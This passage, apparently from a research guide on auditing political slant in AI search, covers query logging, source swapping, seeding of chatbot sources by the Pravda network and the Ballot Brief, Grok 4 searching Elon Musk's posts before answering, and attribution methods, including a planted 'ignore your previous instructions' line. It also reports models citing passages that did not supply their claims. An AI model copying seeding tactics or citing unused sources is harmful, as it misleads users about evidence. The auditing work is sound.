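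The slant in a query can also come from the user. If someone asks about "job-killing wage hikes" and the model searches for those words, the model has only passed the slant on. The log should therefore include the user's question, and the auditor should check whether neutral questions also lead to slanted queries.

Researchers need to replay the model's own queries, because the user's question alone may retrieve different sources. Google told the American broadcaster NPR that AI Overviews can run several related searches in the background and combine the results. This may partly explain why both Xu and colleagues and Kirsten and colleagues found so many cited sites missing from Google's ordinary results.

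Exchanging documents is useful when two models give different answers and have also read different pages. Suppose model A has a slant of −0.30 with its own documents and −0.10 with model B's, while B has −0.25 with A's documents and −0.05 with its own. Changing the documents shifts either model's score by 0.20, while changing the model shifts it by only 0.05, so most of the difference between the two products comes from what they retrieved. The exchange works less well if the models searched for different things. A model that planned to describe the candidates' policies but receives another model's opinion polls may describe the policies from parametric memory instead.

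The closest published test to a replay seems to be NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to write 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. For the most part, the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, but the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often. On these questions, the chatbots' searches didn't appear to favor propaganda.

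The AI summaries above search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the links did, which suggests that some summaries left out corrections that were on the results page. But NPR's standard was easier for the links, which passed if at least one relevant result didn't repeat the false story. Bing also generated summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so the two failure rates cover different sets of questions. And because NPR typed in the users' questions instead of the chatbots' own queries, its comparison can't separate the effect of query wording from the effect of page choice.

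### What five models looked up

Different models asked the same question can retrieve almost entirely different sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models one simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day from October 17 to November 3, 2026. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five for each model, race and day. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day.

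The models' search queries already differed. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and rarely for polls, while Grok searched for a mix of candidates, issues and voting procedures. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind, and more than half of its citations were to news. GPT's most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was PBS and Grok's was the *New York Times*.

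The queries probably explain part of the difference in citations, because a search for a candidate's positions is likely to return the candidate's website. Claude may also have seen government pages in its results and not cited them, or its search tool may have ranked them low. Running Claude's queries through GPT's search tool, and GPT's through Claude's, would show how much of the difference depends on the tool.

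The 10% figure also needs a baseline. Search results vary from run to run, so two answers from the same model might not share many sources either. Miyazaki and Thompson's data include about five answers per race and day, so an auditor could compare the overlap within each model with the overlap between models.

Models from the same company appear to cite similar news outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed about 366,000 citations from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. It used cosine similarity to compare the news outlets the models cited, on a scale from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (the same outlets in the same proportions). Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. The scores are based on totals over thousands of conversations, so they can be high even when two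 models cite different articles on a given question.

Models from one company probably share a search tool as well as much of their training, so we can tell from Yang's result that the company matters, but not which stage of the search is responsible. He also found that the news citations of all three companies' models leaned left. His outlet scores, like those of DeVerna and colleagues, are based on who shares each site, so the lean could again arise because reliable outlets have left-leaning audiences.

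Models can cite different sources without differing in slant. GPT's use of campaign websites, for example, could be balanced if it cites both candidates' sites in each race. To find out whether the differences in sources matter politically, an auditor would have to score the documents for slant and then swap them between models.

### How queries and search engines shape the results

The retrievers in Tang and colleagues' study favored articles that matched the political lean of the query. The researchers gave each list of results a slant score. The difference between the scores for a right-leaning and a left-leaning query measures how strongly the retriever responds to the wording. The average of the two scores is the baseline slant of the retriever and corpus together.

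The gap was about twice as large for a keyword method and for OpenAI's embedding model as for the four embedding models with public weights. The same slanted query can therefore have a larger effect in one search system than in another, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the effect measured in a plain search engine will match the effect in the model's own search tool.

Tang and colleagues also tested about 2,550 real questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives. All six retrievers again favored articles that matched the asker's lean. When the researchers controlled for overlapping vocabulary in the results for their paired queries, most of the gap remained. An auditor therefore can't make a query neutral just by deleting loaded words. It is safer to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each query and use the average of their results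 as the neutral baseline.

Identity cues also affected the quality of the results. Tang and colleagues rewrote each of 4,999 health questions three times with features of African American Language, keeping the content the same. Among 112,165 doctors' replies, all six retrievers ranked the matching one lower for the rewritten questions. A chatbot might avoid this problem if it rephrases questions in standard English before searching, but not if it copies the user's wording. A log of its queries would show which it does.

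The researchers ran these retrievers themselves, but *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (Poudel and Weninger, 2026) provides similar evidence for commercial search. Poudel and Weninger submitted left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral versions of queries on contentious topics to the news sections of three search engines. The engines' results had slants of their own, which politically worded queries made worse. The engines also differed noticeably in which sources they favored.

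A plain search engine can have its own slant, which makes it an unreliable baseline for judging a model's sources. In the American part of their study, Damião and colleagues asked search engines about the most important issues in the election. Among the Google results that mentioned an issue, 83% concerned topics that matter more to Republican voters. With the economy excluded, because it concerns nearly everyone, the figure was still 62%. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo were more evenly balanced. A model whose sources covered both parties' issues equally would therefore look left-leaning compared with Google and roughly neutral compared with Bing. An auditor should run the same queries through several engines and report the range of results.

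AI search engines draw on a wider range of sources than traditional ones, but this doesn't seem to make their results more balanced. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared six AI search engines with two traditional ones on 55,936 queries. Of the domains they found, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' results, yet those engines did no better than the traditional ones on political neutrality or credibility.

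### When one side publishes more

Even a neutral query to a fair search engine will return slanted results if one side wrote most of the relevant pages. Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard tested how often seven chatbots cited partisan websites that resemble local newspapers. Its analysts published the audit in Politico on September 25, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarizes the results. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

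The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). With so few answers, smaller differences between chatbots could easily be chance. The prompts involved 12 partisan sites, six on each side, and may have covered races where such sites were unusually active. The overall rate may therefore not apply to ordinary election questions. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

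Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. Publishing volume could explain this gap without any preference on the model's part, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often. If they had published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning sites, a model that picked articles at random would produce the same ratio.

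To check whether the model preferred one side's pages or was just shown more of them, an auditor can count each side's pages in the search results and calculate what share of them the model cited. For example, if the results contained 300 left-leaning pages and 100 right-leaning ones, and the model cited 60 and 20 of them respectively, it cited 20% of each group, so the imbalance was already in the search results. Rerunning the search with neutral queries would then show whether the model's own queries had favored the left-leaning pages. NewsGuard's published rates cover only the final citations, so they can't show whether an imbalance came from the search or from the model's choice among the results.

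The supply of sources can't fully explain which ones are retrieved, because different products treat the same sites differently. Huo (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers used sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them (*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). The sites were equally available to both companies unless the sites blocked a crawler, as many Japanese newspapers do. Google may have ranked them lower, or its models may have chosen not to use them.

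A single person can also create a large part of the material available for retrieval. The Ballot Brief is an election guide that its operator built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief.

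If Anthropic hadn't changed the model between the rounds, Claude's new habit must have come from a change in the search results, perhaps because the site had risen in the rankings. Giving the same version of Claude saved results from the first round would settle this. If it still ignored the Ballot Brief, the search results had caused the change.

### Deliberate seeding or scarce coverage

Some publishers produce pages mainly to get them into AI answers, a tactic called seeding or "LLM grooming". The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network writes nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

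In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argue for a different explanation, data voids. A data void is a topic that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland, asking each question four times per chatbot and location. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

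Almost all the citations appeared in answers to obscure questions. None of the 96 answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, cited Pravda. It appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to questions from NewsGuard's report and in 20 of the 160 answers to questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they find little else.

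They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading prompts as a test of the situations that bad actors exploit. It adds that repeating the tests later gives different results because fact-checks have since appeared. This is a fair point about the gap between the two rates, but it also supports the data-void explanation, since it implies that chatbots do better once reliable coverage exists.

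Scarce coverage made the citations possible, but it can't be the whole explanation. All four chatbots had much the same web to search, yet ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, Grok-2 cited it six times, and Copilot cited it 28 times in 104 answers (27%). Copilot's search engine or its choice of pages must have made it likely to cite Pravda.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet none of those 14 cited Pravda. According to a methodological appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, each chatbot determined whether to search. Gemini may have answered from parametric memory, made up an answer, or read pages it didn't display. Seeded content can reach a model through pretraining data or live search, and counting citations tests only the live search route.

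Seeding and scarce coverage can also occur together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids, and Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to accident and others to deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would focus on obscure topics, whereas Pravda mass-translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. But a network that republishes everything from those sources will fill many data voids without targeting them.

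A new fabrication also creates a data void, because nobody has yet had reason to write about the invented event. On October 20, 2026, a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

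An auditor can test the two explanations with a saved list of results. In the first test, the auditor removes the seeded pages. If the model stops repeating the claim, it depended on those pages. In the second, the auditor restores them and adds one or two reliable reports. If the model now rejects the claim, better coverage would have prevented the error. If the model drops the claim in the first test but repeats it in the second, more journalism won't fix the problem, because the model gives the seeded pages too much weight even when it has better ones. Neither test shows what the publisher intended. That requires evidence about the publisher.

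### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Readers could not have told from Grok 4's citations alone whether the model or the search engine was responsible for its use of Elon Musk's posts. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and the Palestinians referred to Musk's views. X could have produced such a list by promoting its owner's posts in response to a neutral query.

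The logged queries rule that out for Willison's run. Grok first searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict". It then searched X with the filter "from:elonmusk", which returns only posts from Musk's account, so the slant came from the query.

Small changes to the question changed the search. When Willison replaced "Who do you support" with "Who should one support", Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X and produced a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes tests by the news agency AFP in which Grok looked up Musk's views only for certain questions. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok looked at polls and then searched for Musk's posts. The posts didn't mention the election, but Grok still wrote that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict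 with "Elon's vision".

xAI's explanation, that a model with no opinion of its own looks up what its maker or Musk has said, fits most of this evidence. It would account for the difference between "you" and "one", and for the run in which Grok looked up its own earlier statements. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, suggests a slightly different cause. She thinks the model takes "you" to mean xAI's leadership, so that it is answering a factual question about the company and not trying to agree with it.

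In the reasoning Grok displayed to Willison, the reason given for looking up Musk's views was his influence, and there was no mention of who owns xAI. This is only weak evidence against xAI's account, because a model's displayed reasoning may not be the real cause of its behavior. The account also doesn't explain why training produced the habit.

The system prompt began with a line identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. To narrow down the origin of the searches for Musk, an auditor with access to the model could substitute a different name and company, ask the same questions, and count those searches. If they stopped, the habit needed the identity line as well as whatever the model had learned about Musk and xAI. If they continued, the weights would be enough to produce it. Giving Grok a balanced set of posts in place of Musk's would then show whether his posts had affected the answer.

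xAI's statement, quoted by Willison, described a second fault that began in the same way. Asked for its surname, Grok had none to give, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". In that case the query was harmless, and the trouble came from pages about the model's own earlier behavior. An auditor who repeats a test after a widely reported failure should check the saved results for coverage of that failure, because the model may be reading about its own previous answers.

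## Tracing one answer to its sources or to the model's memory

Auditors can use a log of Grok's searches to check whether Musk's posts reached its context, but not whether they changed what it wrote. They have the same problem with any single answer, where they need to know whether each claim came from the retrieved documents or from the model's parametric memory.

A citation doesn't show whether a claim came from the source or the model's memory, because a page can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. For example, a model may have learned in pretraining that the Congressional Budget Office expected a higher minimum wage to eliminate 500,000 jobs. It can write that figure from memory and then cite a retrieved article that repeats it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a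 statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. An auditor tracing slant needs contributive attribution, but citations are usually corroborative.

### Deleting one document at a time

In leave-one-out, the auditor removes one document, keeps everything else, and calculates how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

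score of document i = log P(answer | question, all documents) − log P(answer | question, all documents except i)

P is the probability the model assigns to the answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, and logarithms turn these tiny products into sums that are easier to work with. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means the document made the answer ten times as probable, and a score near zero means that removing the document made little difference.

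For this test, the auditor feeds the model the original answer token by token, instead of having it write a new one, and records each token's probability. All the scores therefore refer to the same words. To trace a single sentence, the auditor leaves the earlier part of the answer in place and scores only that sentence's tokens. The test requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

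Ten documents require only ten extra runs, but a context split into thousands of sentences or words requires thousands. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers approximations that take less compute, such as having a smaller model discard the parts that seem unimportant. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved that the number of runs needed depends only on the accuracy required, not on the number of parts, as long as the model's output responds smoothly enough when parts of the context fade out. They tested the method on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

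Leave-one-out has a more basic problem when two documents say the same thing. Suppose a model reads articles A and B, both copied from one news agency report, and writes that a higher minimum wage would cost 500,000 jobs. With invented numbers, the probability of that sentence might be:

| Documents in the context | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| A only | 0.80 | −0.22 |
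| B only | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Both | 0.82 | −0.20 |

Removing A lowers the log probability of the sentence from −0.20 to −0.22, so A scores 0.02. B also scores 0.02. Removing both makes the sentence about eight times less probable, so an auditor who looked only at the individual scores would wrongly conclude that neither article mattered.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) and *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) point out this weakness. The simplest remedy is to group near-identical documents, such as copies of one agency report, and delete each group as a whole.

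### Random deletions and Shapley values

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, deletes many parts of the context at once. It splits the context into sentences and makes a random set of deletions, in which each sentence has an even chance of staying. For each set, it records the probability p of the original answer and converts it to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better. It then fits this equation:

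predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 if a sentence stayed in and 0 if it didn't, and each weight w is that sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and it reduces the number of deletions needed. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to find the two important sentences among 98.

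In tests with two small models on question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on the model's attention weights. It also ranked a planted instruction, such as "ignore your previous instructions", as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. However, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that the equation has to be fitted again for every answer.

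Random deletions help with the two copied articles because a quarter of them remove both. An ordinary linear fit to the four rows of the table gives each article a weight of about 1.86, so both now clearly matter. But the fit predicts a probability of 0.63 with one article, when the true figure is 0.80, because a linear model can't capture that the second copy adds almost nothing once the first is present.

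Shapley's averaging over every possible order, used earlier to divide slant between a model and its documents, also works for individual documents. Adding document A first raises the logarithm by 2.08 (from −2.30 to −0.22), and adding it second raises it by 0.02. The average is 1.05, and document B gets the same, so together they account for the full rise of 2.10.

An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the documents, which means 1,024 runs for ten documents and over a million for twenty. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of subsets. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) use at most ten subsets per document, or 100 runs for ten documents. They found that models often ignored the document the retriever had ranked highest or relied mainly on a lower-ranked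 one. In some setups this happened for more than 70% of queries, so a document's rank doesn't reliably indicate its influence.

MaxShapley reduces the computation much further. It has a model break the answer into key points, rate how well each document supports each point, and calculate exact Shapley values from those ratings. Patel and colleagues designed it to pay publishers fairly, and it used less than 6% of the tokens the full calculation needed. But it doesn't test what the model would have written without a document. If the model wrote a claim from memory, any document that supported the claim would still get credit, so MaxShapley can't establish where a claim came from.

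Memory also causes problems for methods based on deletion. If the model in the example had already memorized the job-loss figure, the probability with neither article might be 0.75 instead of 0.10. The two articles' scores would then total only 0.09, even if the model had taken the figure from them. A low score can mean that a document is irrelevant or that the model could have given the same answer without it.

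### Which value does the model repeat?

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the retrieved passages instead of deleting them. They looked for a date or other number that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

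For example, they edited passages about the Seljuk Empire to say it began in 1866. Qwen 2.5 7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the edited passages. When they changed the first iPhone's release date to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, an absurd answer that did come from the documents.

The main test used 800 factual questions, five passages per question, five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and one Llama model:

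| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Document claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

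Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more, perhaps because they store more information. The model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama relied on memory nearly twice as often as the similarly sized Qwen. Varying the number of passages given to Qwen 7B from one to ten made no clear difference. Adding example answers to the prompt raised its rate of relying on memory from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four.

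The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The main test moved dates by 18 to 40 years. When Abbas and colleagues moved them by only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen 7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen 14B. Moving dates by 120 to 200 years raised the rates to 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an impossible date shows good judgment, and Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence.

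The test may also miss a lot of reliance on memory. If a model has memorized a date that also appears in a passage, its answer could come from either. When the passage is edited to give a different date, the model may switch to that date, even if its original answer came from memory. The label therefore describes the model's behavior after the edit, and the original answer could have come from memory much more often than the table indicates.

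### Unedited titles and a model that noticed

In their first version of the test, Abbas and colleagues edited the body of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have the year in its body changed to 2029, and a model that answered 2016 could have taken that year from the title. The test wrongly counted such answers as memory. People exposed the mistake when they labeled 97 answers without seeing the automatic labels. The unedited titles explained 15 of the 18 disagreements between the two sets of labels.

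Depending on the condition, 31% to 95% of the claims first attributed to memory still had the true value visible in a title or in the question. After the researchers edited the titles and dropped questions that contained the value, the rate of attribution to memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Before the correction, the rates clustered between 12% and 22% across datasets, and the researchers first took this for a stable finding.

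Qwen 14B often flagged the edits. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, it gave the false value but also included the true one and a comment that the source looked wrong. No other model did this more than five times. When the passages gave 2029 for the last season of *Jersey Shore*, Qwen 14B repeated the date but added that the dates seemed unusually high. It flagged 43 cases even when dates were moved by only 2 to 5 years, so its objections weren't limited to impossible years.

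These answers could be classified either way, because the model has clearly used both the passage and its memory. Abbas and colleagues counted them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise Qwen 14B's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. In a second round of blind labeling, most disagreements were over these answers, which people tended to attribute to memory. Reporting them separately makes sense in an audit of slant, because a model that repeats a source while casting doubt on it may be showing its own slant.

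### Why checking citations doesn't help

The four larger models cited a passage for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. None of the cited passages contained the value in the claim, because the edit had removed it from all of them. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking only whether it had a citation.

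Abbas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wallat and colleagues (2025), who inserted a statement that a model had already written into a passage with no evidence for it. They then checked whether the model cited that passage. The model did so for 12% to 57% of citations, with the higher figures coming from a condition designed to provoke the behavior. This suggests that a model sometimes writes a claim first and then looks for a passage that matches it.

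The usual automatic check uses a separate model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such a checker was no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the documents, for any of the six models they tested. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what the models have already written.

That explanation doesn't fit their test, in which the cited passages contradicted the claims the model made from memory. A checker that compared the numbers should have caught the mismatch, so this one seems to have missed a changed date in otherwise relevant text. Their argument is stronger for ordinary, unedited documents, because even a perfect checker will approve a citation if the passage contains the claim, whether or not the model used the passage.

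### Ten methods on the same claims

Rerunning every question with edited passages is slow, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether any of ten faster methods could identify claims that came from the model's memory. They scored each method by AUROC, which is the chance that, given one random claim from memory and one from the passages, the method rates the first as more likely to be from memory. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. The table shows averages over the six models.

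| What the method measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value when the documents are removed (two versions) | 0.79 and 0.79 |
| Change in the probability of the whole sentence when the documents are removed (two versions) | 0.70 and 0.67 |
| Effect of removing or isolating particular passages (four versions, including two of leave-one-out) | 0.59 to 0.67 |
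| Whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |
| Whether the model favors its memory or the documents, judged by likelihood | 0.46 |

Most of these were the researchers' own versions of published calculations. They ran ContextCite itself on one model, Qwen 7B, where it scored 0.507 after 64 random deletions per claim. ContextCite is good at finding influential text, but a passage's influence is a weak guide to whether a claim came from it.

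The best methods measured only the disputed value, because many of the other words in a sentence carry no information about where the value came from. They also needed a run without the documents, because a model gives a date with high confidence when a passage states it, whether or not the model could have produced the date from memory. Measurements taken only with the documents present were useless for five of the six models, and the sixth had too few memory claims to interpret.

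The best signal therefore shows what a model knew, which may differ from what it used. Without any documents, Qwen 7B could produce the right value for 220 of the claims. When the passages gave a different value, it answered from memory for only 13.2% of those claims and followed the edited passage for the other 191. Among the claims it couldn't produce on its own, 2.9% came from memory, so knowledge does make reliance on memory more likely.

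The method's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651 when the researchers looked only at claims already in Qwen 7B's memory, which are the ones an auditor most needs to resolve. Labeling suspicious claims for readers didn't work either. Even among the highest-ranked claims, at most 45% came from memory, so most of the labels would have been wrong. The method would do worse still in practice, where the number to examine in an answer isn't given in advance. When it had to search for the suspicious number, its AUROC on Qwen 7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

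Numbers are also an easy case. About 70% of answers in the main test contained a value the researchers could edit, compared with only 16.5% in a test with longer explanations, which are closer to the answers people get when they ask about a policy.

### Teaching the model the documents first

Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen 3 on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Without any documents in the context, Llama's score on a multiple-choice test rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and the smaller Qwen's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had learned the material.

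The researchers then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from documents the models had trained on and three from documents they had never seen. They scored each passage's influence with four attribution methods, ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM, and labeled passages with little influence as ones the model already knew. Guessing would label half the passages correctly, and the best result for any method was 52%. For the two smaller models, the researchers also tried every possible cutoff for the scores, and none did noticeably better.

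Training on the documents also changed which passages seemed important. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. For the three methods that measure the probability of the answer, scores generally fell after training, as expected if the model relied less on the passages. The same page can therefore score high in one model and low in another, or lose its high score after an update, even if its text and the answer stay the same.

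The test is somewhat harsh on these methods because they weren't designed to separate memory from context. An unfamiliar passage can score low because the question didn't require it, and the rule would then mislabel it as known. The labels also record which passages the model was trained on, not which ones it used for a particular answer, since a model can still use a passage in its context even if it was trained on it. Abbas and colleagues' labels are closer to actual use, and deletion did poorly on those too.

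### Reading the model's internal activations

If a model's weights are open, an auditor can examine its activations, or hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for every token at each layer. Several research groups have looked for a pattern in these activations that indicates whether an answer comes from the model's memory or from its context.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, on examples where only one source for the answer was available. If the model could already recall a name, they deleted it from a Wikipedia passage so that the model had to rely on memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in the passage. The probes distinguished the two cases with a macro F1 of up to 0.96 and also worked on other sets of questions.

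A classifier that saw only the text scored about 0.65, so the wording revealed some of the answer but not most of it. The larger concern is that the probe may have learned to detect whether the name was in the passage, rather than whether the model took it from there. In ordinary retrieval, the same fact is often in both the passage and the model's memory. The probes did transfer to prompts that contradicted the model's memory, which is encouraging, but in those prompts the two sources openly conflict.

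In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's hidden states with and without a document in the context. They used the difference to predict whether the document was likely to have been in the model's pretraining data, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine models. They state that this doesn't show which source the model used for a given answer.

They also added random noise to particular layers to test whether those layers carried this information. Noise in the layers they had chosen lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 for Llama and 0.045 for Mistral, while noise in the earliest layers lowered it by 0.26 to 0.41. Noise in one Qwen block had a large effect, but that block overlapped with the early layers. The results suggest that the chosen layers contribute to the signal, but not that the signal affects where the model gets its answers.

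*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from interventions. The researchers gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is, and then asked the model whether its answer had come from the document or its own knowledge. Between the answer and the follow-up question, they edited the model's cache, where it stores intermediate results as it reads and writes, to use for later tokens.

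Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed which source it reported. But copying in the question-and-answer part of the cache from another run, with the same question and answer but a different document, made the model report that run's source every time. The report therefore depends on something left in the cache from answering, not on rereading the document.

The model's reports about its sources may still be inaccurate, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model had named the source they expected. If a document says that the capital of France is Paris, for example, they expected the model to name the document, even though it might have answered from memory.

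Afendulev and colleagues also shifted the stored values in two of the models while the models were answering. They estimated the direction of the shift by running the models on other facts and comparing runs with a relevant document to runs with an irrelevant one. When the prompt told the model to follow a document that made a false claim, such as that the capital of France was Tokyo, a shift toward memory switched 71% of answers in OLMo 3 7B and 51% in Qwen 3 8B to the remembered fact. When the prompt favored memory instead, a shift toward the document switched 85% and 73% of answers to the document's claim. Random shifts of the same size mostly had little effect, but they switched 24% of answers in one condition.

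The internal signal therefore has some effect on the model's choice of source. Afendulev and colleagues can't tell whether the signal represents that a relevant document is available or that the model is using it. The probes have the same ambiguity, which is similar to the gap between knowing and using that limited the best of the ten methods.

These three studies tested simple facts, names and passages, and none measured slant. To test a probe on slant, an auditor could use source substitution to determine on which questions a model's slant follows its documents, then check whether the probe predicts this for new questions. A probe trained on names could easily fail, because a name takes up a few tokens while emphasis is spread over the whole answer. Even a successful probe would show only that a slant came from the weights, and finding which stage of training put it there takes other methods.

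### Tone, emphasis and omission

An auditor could trace every claim in an answer correctly and still miss its slant. Suppose a retrieved report contains both the poverty estimate and the job-loss estimate, and the answer mentions only poverty. Leave-one-out would correctly trace the poverty figure to the report. But the slant comes from omitting the job-loss figure, which leave-one-out can't detect because it scores only tokens the model wrote.

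Tone causes a similar problem. The probability of a fixed text depends on both its wording and its slant, so deleting a document that supplied a memorable phrase can make the original answer much less probable, even if the model would then write an equally slanted answer in different words.

An auditor can avoid this problem by having the model write new answers and scoring those. Patel and colleagues describe this procedure as a baseline for their own method. They generate an answer from each subset of the documents, have a judge model rate it, and subtract the rating of the answer written without documents. They rated quality, but an auditor can have the judge rate slant instead, without telling it which documents the model saw.

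Placebo documents should take the place of the deleted ones, so that the number of documents and their order stay the same. Suppose article A favors a higher minimum wage and article B opposes it. With invented numbers, the average slant over many answers might be:

| | B replaced by a placebo | B included |
|---|---|---|
| A replaced by a placebo | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| A included | −0.50 | −0.35 |

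With both articles, the answers have a slant of −0.35. Article A shifts the slant by −0.30 when added first and by −0.45 when added after B, so its Shapley value is about −0.38. Article B shifts it by +0.30 when added first and by +0.15 when added after A, so its Shapley value is about +0.23. The two values add up to −0.15, and the remaining −0.20 is the model's slant with placebos alone.

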